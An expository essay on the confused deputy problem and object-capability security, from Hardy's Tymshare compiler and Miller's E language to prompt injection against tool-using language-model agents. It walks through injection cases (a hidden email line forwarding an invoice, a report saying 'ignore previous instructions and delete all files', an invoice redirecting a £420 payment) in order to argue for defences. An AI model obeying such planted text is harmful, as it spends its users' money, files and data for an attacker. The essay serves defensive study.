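# Object capabilities and the confused deputy problem in language-model agents

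## Capabilities, access lists and the compiler that overwrote a billing file

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that ends up using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that overwrote its owner's billing records because a user had asked it to write some output there. Users were allowed to choose where their output went, and the compiler was allowed to write in the directory that held the records, so the operating system checked the request and approved it.

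Hardy's remedy was to have programs refer to files through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource (identifies which one an action will affect) and permits its use. Dennis and Van Horn had described an operating system built around capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1965), more than a decade before the accident. Later researchers developed the idea into a style of programming called object-capability security. Researchers now argue over whether the same problem and remedy apply to language-model agents, programs in which an AI model reads documents and messages and then sends email, edits files or runs code for somebody. The terms used in this debate come from file systems and are easiest to learn there.

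### Opening a file by name, and using one that is already open

Suppose Alice types `cp foo.txt bar.txt` on a Unix machine to copy the first file over the second. Alice is the principal, the person or program on whose behalf the action happens. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the term slightly differently in its glossary, as the entity to which a system grants authorizations and therefore the unit of accountability.

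In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro use this command to ask how much authority a copying program needs. The shell, the program that reads what Alice types, passes `cp` two strings. These name two files but carry no permission to use either, so `cp` asks the operating system to open `bar.txt` for writing. The system finds that Alice is running `cp` and checks the file's access list, which is kept with the file and records which principals may use it and how. Alice is on the list, so the file opens.

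Alice's right to the file appears nowhere in the request. The system infers it from who is running the program. Authority that a program exercises this way, by naming a resource without presenting any permission, is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the Unix call for opening a file, which succeeds or fails without the caller choosing any credentials to present.

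This way, `cp` runs with access to every file Alice can reach, even though it needs only two. Miller and Shapiro point out that it needs this broad access because Alice might name any of her files.

Suppose Alice types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` instead. This also copies the first file into the second, but the shell opens both files before `cat` starts and passes it file descriptors rather than names. The two descriptors are all the authority `cat` needs for this job. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)*, a descriptor is a small non-negative integer that marks a position in the process's table of open files. It keeps referring to the same file even if someone later deletes the file's name or gives that name to a different file.

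An open file in this sense is very nearly a capability. Miller and colleagues stop short of calling it one because an access list controls the channel through which one Unix process passes a descriptor to another. In practice, `cat` also still runs with all of Alice's ambient authority on ordinary systems, whether or not it needs it. Miller and Shapiro say capability systems differ from ordinary ones mainly by removing the first style of access, since ordinary systems already have the second.

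The older literature often describes a capability as a ticket or a key. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, for example, defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a person can carry a key without knowing which door it fits, or point at a door without having its key. A capability as defined above is a single reference that both identifies a resource and allows its holder to use it.

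### Are access lists and capabilities the same thing?

Suppose a table has a row for each user and a column for each file, and each cell lists what that user may do to that file. An access list is a column of the table, stored with the file. A list of capabilities is a row, stored with the user or program. Both are drawn from the same cells, so for a long time many people thought access lists and capabilities were two ways of storing the same facts.

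Miller and colleagues use the term "Equivalence Myth" for the claim that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. Their best argument against it is that the two refer in opposite directions. An access list is kept with the file and refers to the people who may use it, so a program needs a separate way to specify which file it wants, which requires a shared set of names. A program holds a capability itself, and because the capability refers to the file, it can both identify the file and grant permission to use it.

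They also object that the table shows who may do what at one moment but leaves out the rules for changing its cells, which is where the two designs differ. Whoever can change one entry on a file's access list can generally change the entire list, for every user of that file, whereas a program in a capability system manages the entries in its own list. And because an access list has to name its subjects, administrators prefer subjects that rarely change. In practice the lists name user accounts, so every program Alice runs has her permissions.

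Miller and colleagues distinguish the limits inherent in access lists from those that are only habit. They accept that the table is general enough to describe both designs, and they present the points about accounts and editing as true of access-list systems in practice. The only property they call impossible for an access list is the one Hardy's compiler lacked, that designating a resource always brings the authority to use it.

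### Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor

Dennis and Van Horn, at MIT, studied computers that run many people's programs at the same time. Such a computer has to let programs share data while preventing a faulty program from damaging another program's work. They designed, on paper, the operations that a supervisor, the core of an operating system, would use to do this.

A process in their scheme is a thread of control moving through the instructions of a program. It runs inside a sphere of protection, meaning the set of things it may touch, and a list of capabilities, or C-list, specifies that sphere. Each entry in the list locates some object and records what the process may do with it. For a segment, which is a block of stored words and also does duty as a file, the entry allows one of five kinds of use:

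| Mark | What the process may do with the segment |
|---|---|
| X | execute it as a program |
| R | read it as data |
| XR | execute and read |
| RW | read and write |
| XRW | execute, read and write |

Another mark shows whether the holder owns the object. An owner can also delete the object or grant others access to it. Entries can stand for things other than segments, such as input and output operations, directories, and control over a subordinate process.

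To reach a word in memory, the program supplies two numbers: the position in the C-list of a capability for some segment, and the location of the word within that segment. If the first number is 4, the system goes to the fourth entry, finds the segment, and checks that the entry allows this kind of access. If the entry allows only execution and the program is trying to write, or if there is no fourth entry, the process halts with what Dennis and Van Horn call a sphere violation, and the computation that set up the process takes over.

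A program can therefore make up numbers without gaining any new access. If it writes 7 in place of 4, it gets at most the seventh item it already holds, and the same 7 in another sphere refers to an entry in a different list. Access comes from the entry, which the supervisor keeps.

This only works if the program cannot write to its own C-list. The first machine to run these operations was a PDP-1 at MIT, a small timesharing computer with five typewriter terminals. It kept each C-list at fixed locations in the process's own memory, but the program could not read or change those locations, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of capability computers. A more ambitious machine at the University of Chicago, begun in 1967 and never completed, kept capabilities and ordinary data in separate registers and separate segments, so no arithmetic on data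 could produce a capability.

New spheres start out empty. To test a doubtful program, a process creates an inferior sphere and copies in the capabilities the program should have, optionally with reduced rights. For instance, it may grant permission to execute a segment but not to read it. The process can't grant anything that its own list doesn't already imply.

This design still uses names, but in a smaller role. A directory is an object that pairs names with capabilities, and a process holding a capability for a directory can present a name and receive the matching capability. When someone logs in, the supervisor gives the new process a capability for that person's root directory, which lets the process reach everything the person owns. A C-list therefore keeps a program's authority small only if the capabilities put in it give access to little.

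Dennis and Van Horn also proposed the protected entry point, which matters a good deal for Hardy's story. It was meant for a routine that updates shared data for many callers, where the routine must be able to alter the data but the callers must not be able to alter it directly. A call to the routine starts a process that runs with the routine's C-list instead of the caller's, and the supervisor adds to that list a copy of one capability chosen by the caller. The limit of one is less restrictive than it sounds, because the capability can be for a whole directory. The routine's own data and the caller's contribution sit at different positions in the list, so the routine can tell them apart.

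### The compiler at Tymshare

Tymshare sold computer time to outside customers, and in about 1977 its operating system protected files much as Unix did. Hardy calls the compiler story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. By 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability operating system called KeyKOS, so he had an interest in arguing for capabilities. But his argument depends little on the story, since anyone can check the logic.

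The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and customers ran it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they had changed the compiler to collect statistics in a file called `(SYSX)STAT` and hard-coded that name. To let the compiler write the file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its home directory, in this case SYSX.

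The company's billing file, `(SYSX)BILL`, was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considers several ways to fix this inside the compiler and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse any output file in another directory, but customers had good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse only files in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the output code before anyone had thought of that name, and a person with legitimate access to the directory might reasonably want output there. Refusing only the exact name `(SYSX)BILL` would leave the directory's other sensitive files unprotected,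 and somebody would have to amend the compiler each time another was added.

The compiler's output code was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, it became wrong on the day the staff granted the license, which they did for the statistics code, a different part of the program. To foresee the problem, they would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was unclear what they should have done. Patching the operating system's rules went no better. Each clause that allowed a new category of access opened a security hole in a previously secure program, and each restriction broke a legitimate one. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

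In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The user lent it all of his or her own authority by running it, and the license gave it more. Its programmers intended it to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents" because a request to open a file consisted only of a name.

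Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler had selected the user's authority, its request to open `(SYSX)BILL` would have failed, as it should. Hardy doesn't dispute that this would have prevented the accident, but objects that the fix didn't generalize. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, some kinds of authority on the system had nothing to do with files, and the changes spread through the system.

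The distinctions in *Capability Myths Demolished* help explain why the hats fall short. Authority is no longer ambient once a program has to select it, and Miller and colleagues regard that as the minimum for building a deputy that people cannot confuse. But the program still receives the file's name separately from the right to open it, and the programmer has to match the two correctly at every call. Miller and colleagues compare this to carrying a ring of keys. Someone who remembers what each key is for will be fine, but someone who tries every key in a door until one turns is no better off than with ambient authority.

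Hardy also asks the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Suppose the staff withdraw the license for the whole directory and put the compiler on the access list of `(SYSX)STAT` alone. The billing file is now safe, but a user can still name `(SYSX)STAT` as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics because it needs permission to write that file. If the system instead requires both the user and the compiler to have permission, the compiler can no longer record statistics for ordinary users, who have no right to write the file. Cutting a deputy's authority down to what it needs limits the damage, possibly by a lot, but the deputy can still be confused into misusing whatever authority remains. *Capability Myths Demolished* simplifies the story by making the billing file itself the one the compiler has to write. In that version the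 compiler has no excess access to remove, and the fault lies entirely in the purpose for which it uses the access it has.

In the capability solution, the compiler writes to both files through capabilities. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for the statistics file, and the user who runs it passes another for the place where the debugging output should go. The compiler uses the first to record statistics and the second to write the output. It needs no file names, and the system doesn't consult an access list when the compiler writes. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass. Typing `(SYSX)BILL` has no effect, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. This is broadly the same arrangement as Dennis and Van Horn's protected entry point.

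Hardy summarized the lesson as "don't separate designation from authority", which Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by practitioners of the approach, repeats with approval. Programmers can ignore this advice. A deputy that keeps its capabilities in a table and lets each client pick one is open to confusion again, a point made in a reply to Karp (2026) in *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list thread among capability researchers.

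Some of Hardy's broader claims for capabilities are harder to assess because they rest on a designer's experience, not on measurements or repeatable comparisons. He reports that the designers had feared capabilities would take up most of the machine's storage, but found that their systems were usually smaller than comparable systems based on access lists, with excellent performance. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both, and concludes that capabilities have to be the foundation. If that holds generally, it would discourage anyone hoping to add them to existing software.

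### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or send a message. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does those things. It supplies the model's input, reads the output, carries out any action the output requests, adds the result to the next input, and repeats this until the task is over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. Some engineers use a separate word, scaffold, for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, a usage Hugging Face tries to clarify in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). In the simpler, broader usage, an agent is a model plus a harness.

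A tool is something the harness can run when the model outputs a request for it, such as a web search or a program that sends email. The tool menu is the list of tools shown to the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, the agent's software requests this list from a service. The list may be shorter or longer depending on the authorization sent with the request.

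A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a request on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls the tool `search` with the single argument "otters". The model writes the request, and surrounding software carries it out. Dennis and Van Horn used "capability" to mean an unforgeable reference, but some papers use "capability gating" to mean limiting which tools a model is offered, and people who work on AI more often use "capability" to mean a model's skill.

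Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model do something unintended or unauthorized. NIST, the US standards institute, covers it in the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* explains that, in NIST's terms, an injection is direct when a user types the text into the prompt. It is indirect when an attacker plants the text in material the agent will read later, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize the day's email, and a message from a stranger contains a line telling the reader to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it next outputs a call to the email tool with that address as an argument. The harness then sends the invoice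 unless something stops the call.

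## The object-capability view: references as the only source of authority

In the object-capability view, a program should be able to affect only things that someone has given it a reference to, and people should give it as few references as its job allows. The agent that mailed Alice's invoice to a stranger was supposed to summarize the day's email, which does not require sending any. A programmer who holds this view would ask why the agent had access to a tool for sending email.

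Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives the longest account of the reasoning and describes E, a programming language that enforces the rule. Electric Communities created the first version of E from a restricted form of Java and used it to build a social virtual world. The company released E as open source when its business plans changed.

Miller uses the card game Solitaire to show what is wrong with ordinary systems. The game needs to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks, and perhaps save a score in one file. On Windows or Unix it runs with all of its user's authority, so a corrupted copy could search the user's email and sell what it found. Under the principle of least authority, each component should get only the authority its present job needs. A list of permissions fixed before the program starts tends to fit badly because those needs change as the program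 runs. Miller wants programs to pass authority in the requests they already make of one another, so that each component receives it when a job requires it.

### Four ways to get a reference

An object is a bundle of code and private data. Objects interact by sending messages, which look like calls in most languages. Suppose a word processor uses a spell checker that a stranger wrote. The call `checker.check(document)` sends `checker` a message containing a reference to `document`. The spell checker can use that reference directly, without needing to know the file's name.

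Most object languages already work like this, and E differs mainly in what it forbids. A program in E can't turn a number into a reference, as C++ programs can, or reach into another object's private data. It also can't leave things in global variables for any other object to find, as Java programs can. Under these restrictions, one object can affect another only by sending messages along references, so those references are the system's only capabilities. This design is the object-capability model. It doesn't control access to plain data such as the number 7, since anyone who can work out a number can have it.

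Miller then lists every way for an object to come to hold a reference. In terms of the word processor, `editor`, they are:

1. Initial conditions: `editor` already held a reference to `document` at the moment the analysis begins.
2. Parenthood: `editor` creates `document`, and for that moment holds the only reference to it.
3. Endowment: `editor` holds a reference to `document` and creates `checker` with a copy of that reference built in.
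4. Introduction: `editor` holds references to both `checker` and `document`, and sends `checker` a message that includes the reference to `document`.

Assigning to variables can rearrange references or lose them, but never produces a new one.

These rules imply that if two groups of objects have no references between them in either direction, they can never become connected. Miller's phrase for this is "only connectivity begets connectivity". Parenthood adds the new object to its creator's group. Endowment gives the new object references only to things its creator could already reach, which are in that same group. Introduction requires a sender that already holds references to both the recipient and the object it passes along, so all three must be in the same group. Since no single step can connect the groups, no sequence of steps can. And because messages travel only along references, nothing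 in one group can ever affect anything in the other.

This works only if the arrows count in both directions. If `editor` refers to both `checker` and `document`, following the arrows forward gives no path from `checker` to `document`, but `editor` can pass either one a reference to the other at any time.

The result also covers only effects that follow the rules. Miller excludes covert channels, in which one program signals to another by, for example, varying how busy it keeps the processor. Objects that represent hardware are another exception, since two programs with network connections could communicate through the outside world.

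People rarely want complete separation, because the spell checker has to see the document. It is more practical to join two clusters through one or two objects. The code of those objects then determines what passes between the clusters, so a programmer who wants to control the traffic has only a small amount of code to get right.

### A read-only file, and a reference that stops working

The call `checker.check(document)` gives the stranger's code full and permanent use of the document. If the word processor's author wants the spell checker to read the text but not change it, a few lines will do:

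```
function makeReadOnly(file):
    return new object:
        on read():
            return file.read()
```

The word processor now calls `checker.check(makeReadOnly(document))`. The new object implements `read` but not `write` or `delete`, so those two messages fail. It holds a private reference to the real file, and the spell checker can't get that reference. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation.

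The author may also want the access to end when the check is over:

```
function makeRevocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = new object:
        on any message m:
            if enabled: pass m to target, return the reply
            otherwise: fail
    switch = new object:
        on disable():
            enabled = false
    return forwarder, switch
```

The word processor gives the spell checker `forwarder` and keeps `switch`. While `enabled` is true, the spell checker can use the forwarder as if it were the document. After a call to `switch.disable()`, the spell checker gets only errors. If it has passed the forwarder to another object, that object loses access too. Redell described this arrangement, now known as the caretaker, in 1974.

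Neither piece of code needs a change to the system's access rules. The only rule is that an object holding a reference can send messages along it, and this applies to wrappers just as it does to files. The restriction is ordinary code inside the wrapper, so no administrator has to define a read-only mode, and a programmer can write more unusual restrictions too. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) suggests capabilities that work only once, work only at certain times or places, or require payment. Wrappers can also be combined, so the word processor can put a read-only wrapper inside a revocable one and pass on a reference to the result.

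Miller sees a safety advantage in this. If only the operating system can enforce restrictions, every new kind of restriction adds code that all users depend on. A bug in the word processor's wrapper, however, endangers little beyond the document, because the wrapper has no authority over anything else.

A wrapper can still leak. If `read` returned an object that held a reference to the whole file, the spell checker could get around the restriction. Miller's remedy is the membrane, which puts a forwarder around every reference that passes through it in either direction and connects all the forwarders to one switch. Plain data goes through unwrapped, since nobody can withdraw what a program has already read. A spell checker that loses access to the document may still have a copy of the text.

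### Permission and authority

Miller's distinction between permission and authority makes the forwarder easier to reason about. A program has permission to use the things it can access directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including what it can get other programs to do.

Habitat Chronicles illustrates this with the Unix password file. An ordinary user has no permission to change that file but may run the `passwd` command, which does. The user therefore has the authority to change their own password. The command also has permission to delete the file, but it offers no way to request this, so the user has no authority to delete it. Similarly, the Tymshare customer had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to do so, because the compiler would write wherever the customer told it to.

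Looking only at permissions can therefore miss a danger. Working out a program's eventual authority exactly isn't feasible either, because the answer depends on what every program along the way will do. Miller's solution is to calculate sets that are certain to be large enough:

*EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA*

*EA* is the authority that programs will actually acquire. An analyst gets *TA* by looking only at the arrows between objects and assuming that every object will do the worst it can. This is easy and safe, but too pessimistic to be much use here, since it allows for the read-only wrapper handing over the file. The analyst gets *BA* by reading the code of a few trusted objects, such as the wrapper, and assuming the worst about all the others. If a dangerous access is missing from *BA*, it is also missing from *EA* and cannot happen. Miller reports that a later tool called SCOLL could calculate such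 bounds for several patterns, including the caretaker.

### The objections about revocation and confinement

By 2003 many security researchers believed that capabilities were seriously flawed because they could not be revoked or kept from spreading. *Capability Myths Demolished* calls these beliefs the Irrevocability Myth and the Confinement Myth, and names a third, the Equivalence Myth, about access lists.

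Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that revocation was "infeasible" in systems built on unforgeable references, although the caretaker was 27 years old by then. Miller and Shapiro answer that the 2001 analysis counted only permissions. The spell checker still has permission to use the forwarder after the word processor disables it, and it never had permission to use the document. A table of permissions therefore looks the same before and after, even though the spell checker has lost its authority over the document. Miller and colleagues grant that the myth has some truth in it, since the holder keeps the capability, which merely stops being useful. They also address the worry that passing messages through long chains of forwarders would be slow. Two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, avoid most of that delay by storing where each chain ends.

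I find no good rejoinder in this literature to the reply on revocation, but a related complaint has more force.

In 1984 Karger and Herbert pointed out that a security officer investigating an incident needs to know who can reach the compromised object. If people reach it through a forwarder, an object that relays their requests, a list of permissions would show the forwarder but not the people who use it. Habitat Chronicles concedes that a capability system cannot tell who has access, but argues that access lists only seem to do better, because people share passwords. An assistant who logs in with the boss's password is recorded as the boss. A forwarder can at least record whom it was made for and when it was used, if a programmer built that in before the incident.

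The confinement problem comes from Lampson, who asked in 1973 how a customer can run an untrusted program on private data without the program leaking it. The most influential argument that capabilities can't manage this was Boebert's, from 1984. It concerns a system with two levels of secrecy, in which information may flow up but not down:

1. A low-level program holds a capability to write to a low-level block of memory. It stores a copy of that capability in the block itself.
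2. A high-level program, which may read low-level memory, reads the block and so obtains the capability.
3. The high-level program uses it to write secrets into the low-level block.

Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if programs can send capabilities anywhere they can send data. Most capability systems separate capabilities from data, so a program at one level can have the right to read data from another level without the right to read capabilities from it. The attack then fails at the second step. In systems where a capability is just a string of bits, such as a long password, they agree that Boebert's result holds unless the designers take extra measures.

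Miller and Shapiro go further and write the program that was supposed to be impossible. Their customer, Cassie, wants to use a calculator written by Max, whom she doesn't trust. Max supplies only code, in a package with a mark guaranteeing that it contains no references. Cassie starts the calculator and supplies whatever references it gets. If she gives it none that lead outside, it can't send her figures out. To let a low-level program communicate with a high-level one, she creates a variable that accepts only integers, gives the first program a function that writes to it, and gives the second a function that reads from it. The low-level program can then send numbers to the high-level one but receive nothing back, and no capability can pass in either direction because a capability is not an integer. Miller and Shapiro quote Boebert as later calling the 1984 paper no more than "an offhand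 remark".

This works because Cassie starts the program herself. If Max offers the calculator as a service on his own website, she can't tell what else it is connected to, and Miller and Shapiro don't claim to confine it. Miller describes other guarantees that weaken when objects are on machines that don't trust each other. Cryptography can make a reference practically impossible to guess, but the network carries only bits. Any program that can send data can therefore also send a capability, and Boebert's attack works again. Revocation also becomes less reliable, because the message that throws the switch may never arrive. Miller proposes a switch that disables itself when it loses contact with its owner, which still leaves a short period of unwanted access. Agents often use services on other companies' machines, where these weaker guarantees would apply.

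### Which properties protect a deputy

Why did so many capable researchers believe the two myths? Miller and colleagues think that people were using one word for several designs. They compare four, and these are the properties that matter most here:

| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as rows of a table | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation without authority | impossible | possible | no | yes |
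| No ambient authority | no | no | yes | yes |
| Resources can hold capabilities themselves | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| Passing on a capability requires access to the recipient | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |

The myths that capabilities can't be revoked and can't be confined are true of physical keys, but not of object capabilities. A door can't hold a key to another door, so nobody can build a forwarder that would make access revocable. People can also give copies of a key to anyone they like, so nobody can confine it.

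The first two rows concern confused deputies. A program with ambient authority can't identify the authority it is using, so it can't keep track of what that authority is for. The "switch hats" call at Tymshare dealt with this but left the programmer to match each authority with the right file.

Under the rule "no designation without authority", a request that names a resource must also carry the authority to use it, so the deputy doesn't have to match names with authorities. This rules out ambient authority, because every request includes the authority it needs. It also makes the purpose of each capability clear. If a capability is passed as the destination for debugging output, the programmer doesn't have to work out later what it is for.

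Miller and colleagues say that with this property, one common type of confusion, in which someone designates a resource they have no right to use, "simply cannot occur". But they also say that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A compiler that mixed up two capabilities it had properly received would still write to the wrong place.

### How far the idea has been tried

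Miller argues that least authority reduces risk most when people apply it at several scales at once: among the people in an organization, the programs one person runs, the modules of a program, and the objects in a module. He illustrates this with a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are resources. Each row's height is the chance that an attacker takes over that program, and each column's width is the damage that misuse of that resource would do. A cell is shaded if the program has authority over the resource, so the total shaded area represents the total risk. If least authority removes half of that area at one scale and half of the remainder at the next, a quarter is left, and applying it at smaller scales reduces the area further.

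The halves are only an illustration, since Miller says nobody yet knows how to measure these quantities. The working examples were also small. They included CapDesk, a desktop on which choosing a file gives a program access to that file, and an experimental web browser in which outside reviewers found many vulnerabilities. Miller admits that Erlang, a language used in telephone switches, had demonstrated far more robustness in practice than E had. The case for E in 2006 therefore rested much more on the logic of references than on a record of surviving attacks.

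Later programmers have tried to bring the object-capability discipline to languages that people already use. Van Cutsem (2024) gives four conditions under which sharing a reference amounts to delegating authority, and checks JavaScript against them. Programs must be unable to forge references and able to store them privately, and JavaScript meets both conditions. There must also be no global state that programs can change and no ambient authority that a programmer can't withhold. Meeting these two conditions in JavaScript requires extra measures, such as loading each module into its own empty environment. Hardened JavaScript provides such environments, called compartments, which initially can't even contact a website. According to its page on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, Agoric and MetaMask rely on it to contain plug-ins and smart contracts written by others. These are commercial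 uses in which a malicious plug-in could steal money directly.

### The promise for agents

Advocates see language-model agents as a new case of an old mistake. Shreves argues on a personal website that an attacker can simply ask an AI system with ambient authority for anything it already has the power to provide, without hacking it. *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents write code in a capability-safe form of the Scala language instead of calling tools directly.

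*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by the security software company Semgrep, is one of the more detailed statements of this view. It considers an agent connected to services for files, a database, email and a command line. The model can use every tool from all four, whatever the task, so an instruction hidden in an email can lead it to run a command on the user's computer. Semgrep proposes an addition to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, that would require an agent to request capabilities for each task.

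In the essay's example, a user asks for a summary of the first-quarter reports. The agent requests permission to read one folder for five minutes. The server compares the request with its own policy and issues a capability that covers no more than both allow. One of the reports contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and delete all files. The model follows it and calls the deletion tool, but the server refuses the call because the agent has no capability for deleting anything.

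Semgrep promises to limit what an attacker gains, but not that the model will recognize the attack. Someone who takes control of an agent holding only this capability can't write to any file, read outside the folder, continue after the capability expires, or use other servers' tools. More generally, the essay recommends giving agents capabilities for particular resources instead of credentials for whole accounts. These capabilities should allow only what the task needs and expire when it ends. An agent that delegates part of a job to another agent should pass along a weaker capability than its own.

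These expectations are reasonable if servers enforce the checks, but they also depend on conditions outside the example. In the example, the agent made its request before it read the report. After reading it, the agent could ask for permission to delete files, and the server's policy or a human approver would have to refuse. Semgrep's rollout plan also includes a stage in which calls without a capability fall back on ambient authority, and an attacker would presumably prefer such calls.

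The essay's own design does not support its further claim that object-capability systems have "No confused deputies". In the sample tool call, the agent passes a file path and a capability identifier as separate arguments. The server checks that the capability covers the path, so authority is no longer ambient, but the agent still designates the file separately from the right to use it. By the standard of Miller and colleagues, this is the arrangement with keys. An agent that holds one capability from its user and another from its operator still has to choose the right one for each path, and a language model makes that choice after reading the attacker's text.

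## The view that tool-using language models are confused deputies by construction

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks developers should expect a language model to make bad choices after reading an attacker's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025), the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can reach.

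### No boundary between instructions and data

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into the name box, a visitor can get the database to run SQL by typing it there. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

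David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce. It receives the developer's instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and predicts the next token from all of them. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, both requests are part of that sequence.

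Under Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor, a process could read a segment marked R but could not execute it as a program. A prompt has no equivalent mark to separate data from instructions. A harness can add a sentence saying that the next passage is only data, but that sentence is also text, which the model may or may not follow.

Researchers are trying to detect injected text, mark it, and train models to give it less weight. David C thinks these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he expects them to make attacks rarer without ending them.

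The argument describes current models better than it predicts future ones. People also take in instructions and information through the same eyes and mostly tell them apart, so a model might learn to do so without anyone building the distinction in. David C leaves room for this, writing only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. But if the distinction is learned rather than enforced, an attacker can keep rewording a message until the model gets it wrong. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable when the result is a bad summary, but not when it is an irreversible action and the attacker can try again.

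A designer should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use all of its tools, and should therefore constrain those tools with ordinary code. Logging failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still practising. David C says the job may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too great. He also recommends lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed this rule accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

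### An invoice for 420 pounds

Suppose Alice has an assistant with a tool called `pay(account, amount)`, which sends money from her bank account. She asks it to pay a printer's invoice for £420. The printer's account number is 5512, but somebody has added an instruction to the invoice, in small type, for payment software to use account 8090 instead. The model outputs `pay("8090", 420)`. The harness carries out the call, and the bank sends the money because the request came with Alice's credentials.

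Most of this has a counterpart at Tymshare:

| | Hardy's compiler | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | the compiler | the model and its harness |
| Party without authority | a customer with no right to the billing file | whoever added the line to the invoice |
| Authority misused | the home files license | permission to pay from Alice's account |
| What that party designated | `(SYSX)BILL`, as the place for debugging output | account 8090, as the payee |
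| Check that passed | the compiler had the license | the request had Alice's credentials |
| Loss | the billing records | £420 |

The comparison is less exact for the people who supplied the harmful input, because only the Tymshare customer had been invited to supply any. Tymshare let its customers name an output file, and this customer chose a harmful name. The person who altered the invoice had no invitation to tell Alice's assistant anything.

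The assistant can't ignore what the invoice says, though, because that is where it finds the amount and probably the account number. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The recipe says to bake at 350°F, and the agent should follow that instruction even though it comes from a stranger.

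The two cases also differ in where the authority comes from. The compiler had two authorities and used the wrong one, whereas Alice's assistant has only Alice's and would use the same permission for the correct payment as for the fraudulent one. Tymshare's "switch hats" call would not help. If the assistant announced that it was paying account 8090 by Alice's authority, the payment would still go through, because Alice may pay anyone she likes.

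### Confusion about authority and confusion about instructions

A deputy can be confused about authority, meaning which principal's permission a call uses, or about instructions, meaning whose wishes the call serves. Hardy's compiler was confused only about authority. Its code always distinguished the statistics from the debugging output, but, as Hardy complained, it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two it was writing.

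The compiler also read its customers' Fortran programs, which, like the invoice, were text from outsiders. A customer could have written a comment asking the compiler to overwrite the billing file, and nothing would have happened, because the compiler only translated programs and did not carry out requests written in them.

An agent can be confused in either way, or in both at once. Suppose the assistant now works for Alice's whole firm, using the firm's bank credentials, and Bob may spend no more than £100. If it pays the genuine £420 invoice at Bob's request, it has understood him correctly but used authority he doesn't have. If it pays the altered invoice at Alice's request, she has permission to spend the money, but the payment benefits a thief. If it pays the altered invoice at Bob's request, it makes both mistakes.

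Writers on agents use Hardy's term for different halves of this. Siu and colleagues keep it for confusion about authority. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary, where the employee may not open the personnel database but the agent may. If *R* is the set of permitted accesses, a confused deputy attack occurs when

*(user, resource) ∉ R* but *(agent, resource) ∈ R*.

They define indirect prompt injection separately, as a case where the instruction came from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, instead applies "confused deputy" to an agent that injected text has redirected toward an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, use the term the same way,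 but note that in the traditional problem it was unclear which principal the deputy was serving, while with agents it is unclear what the principal wanted.

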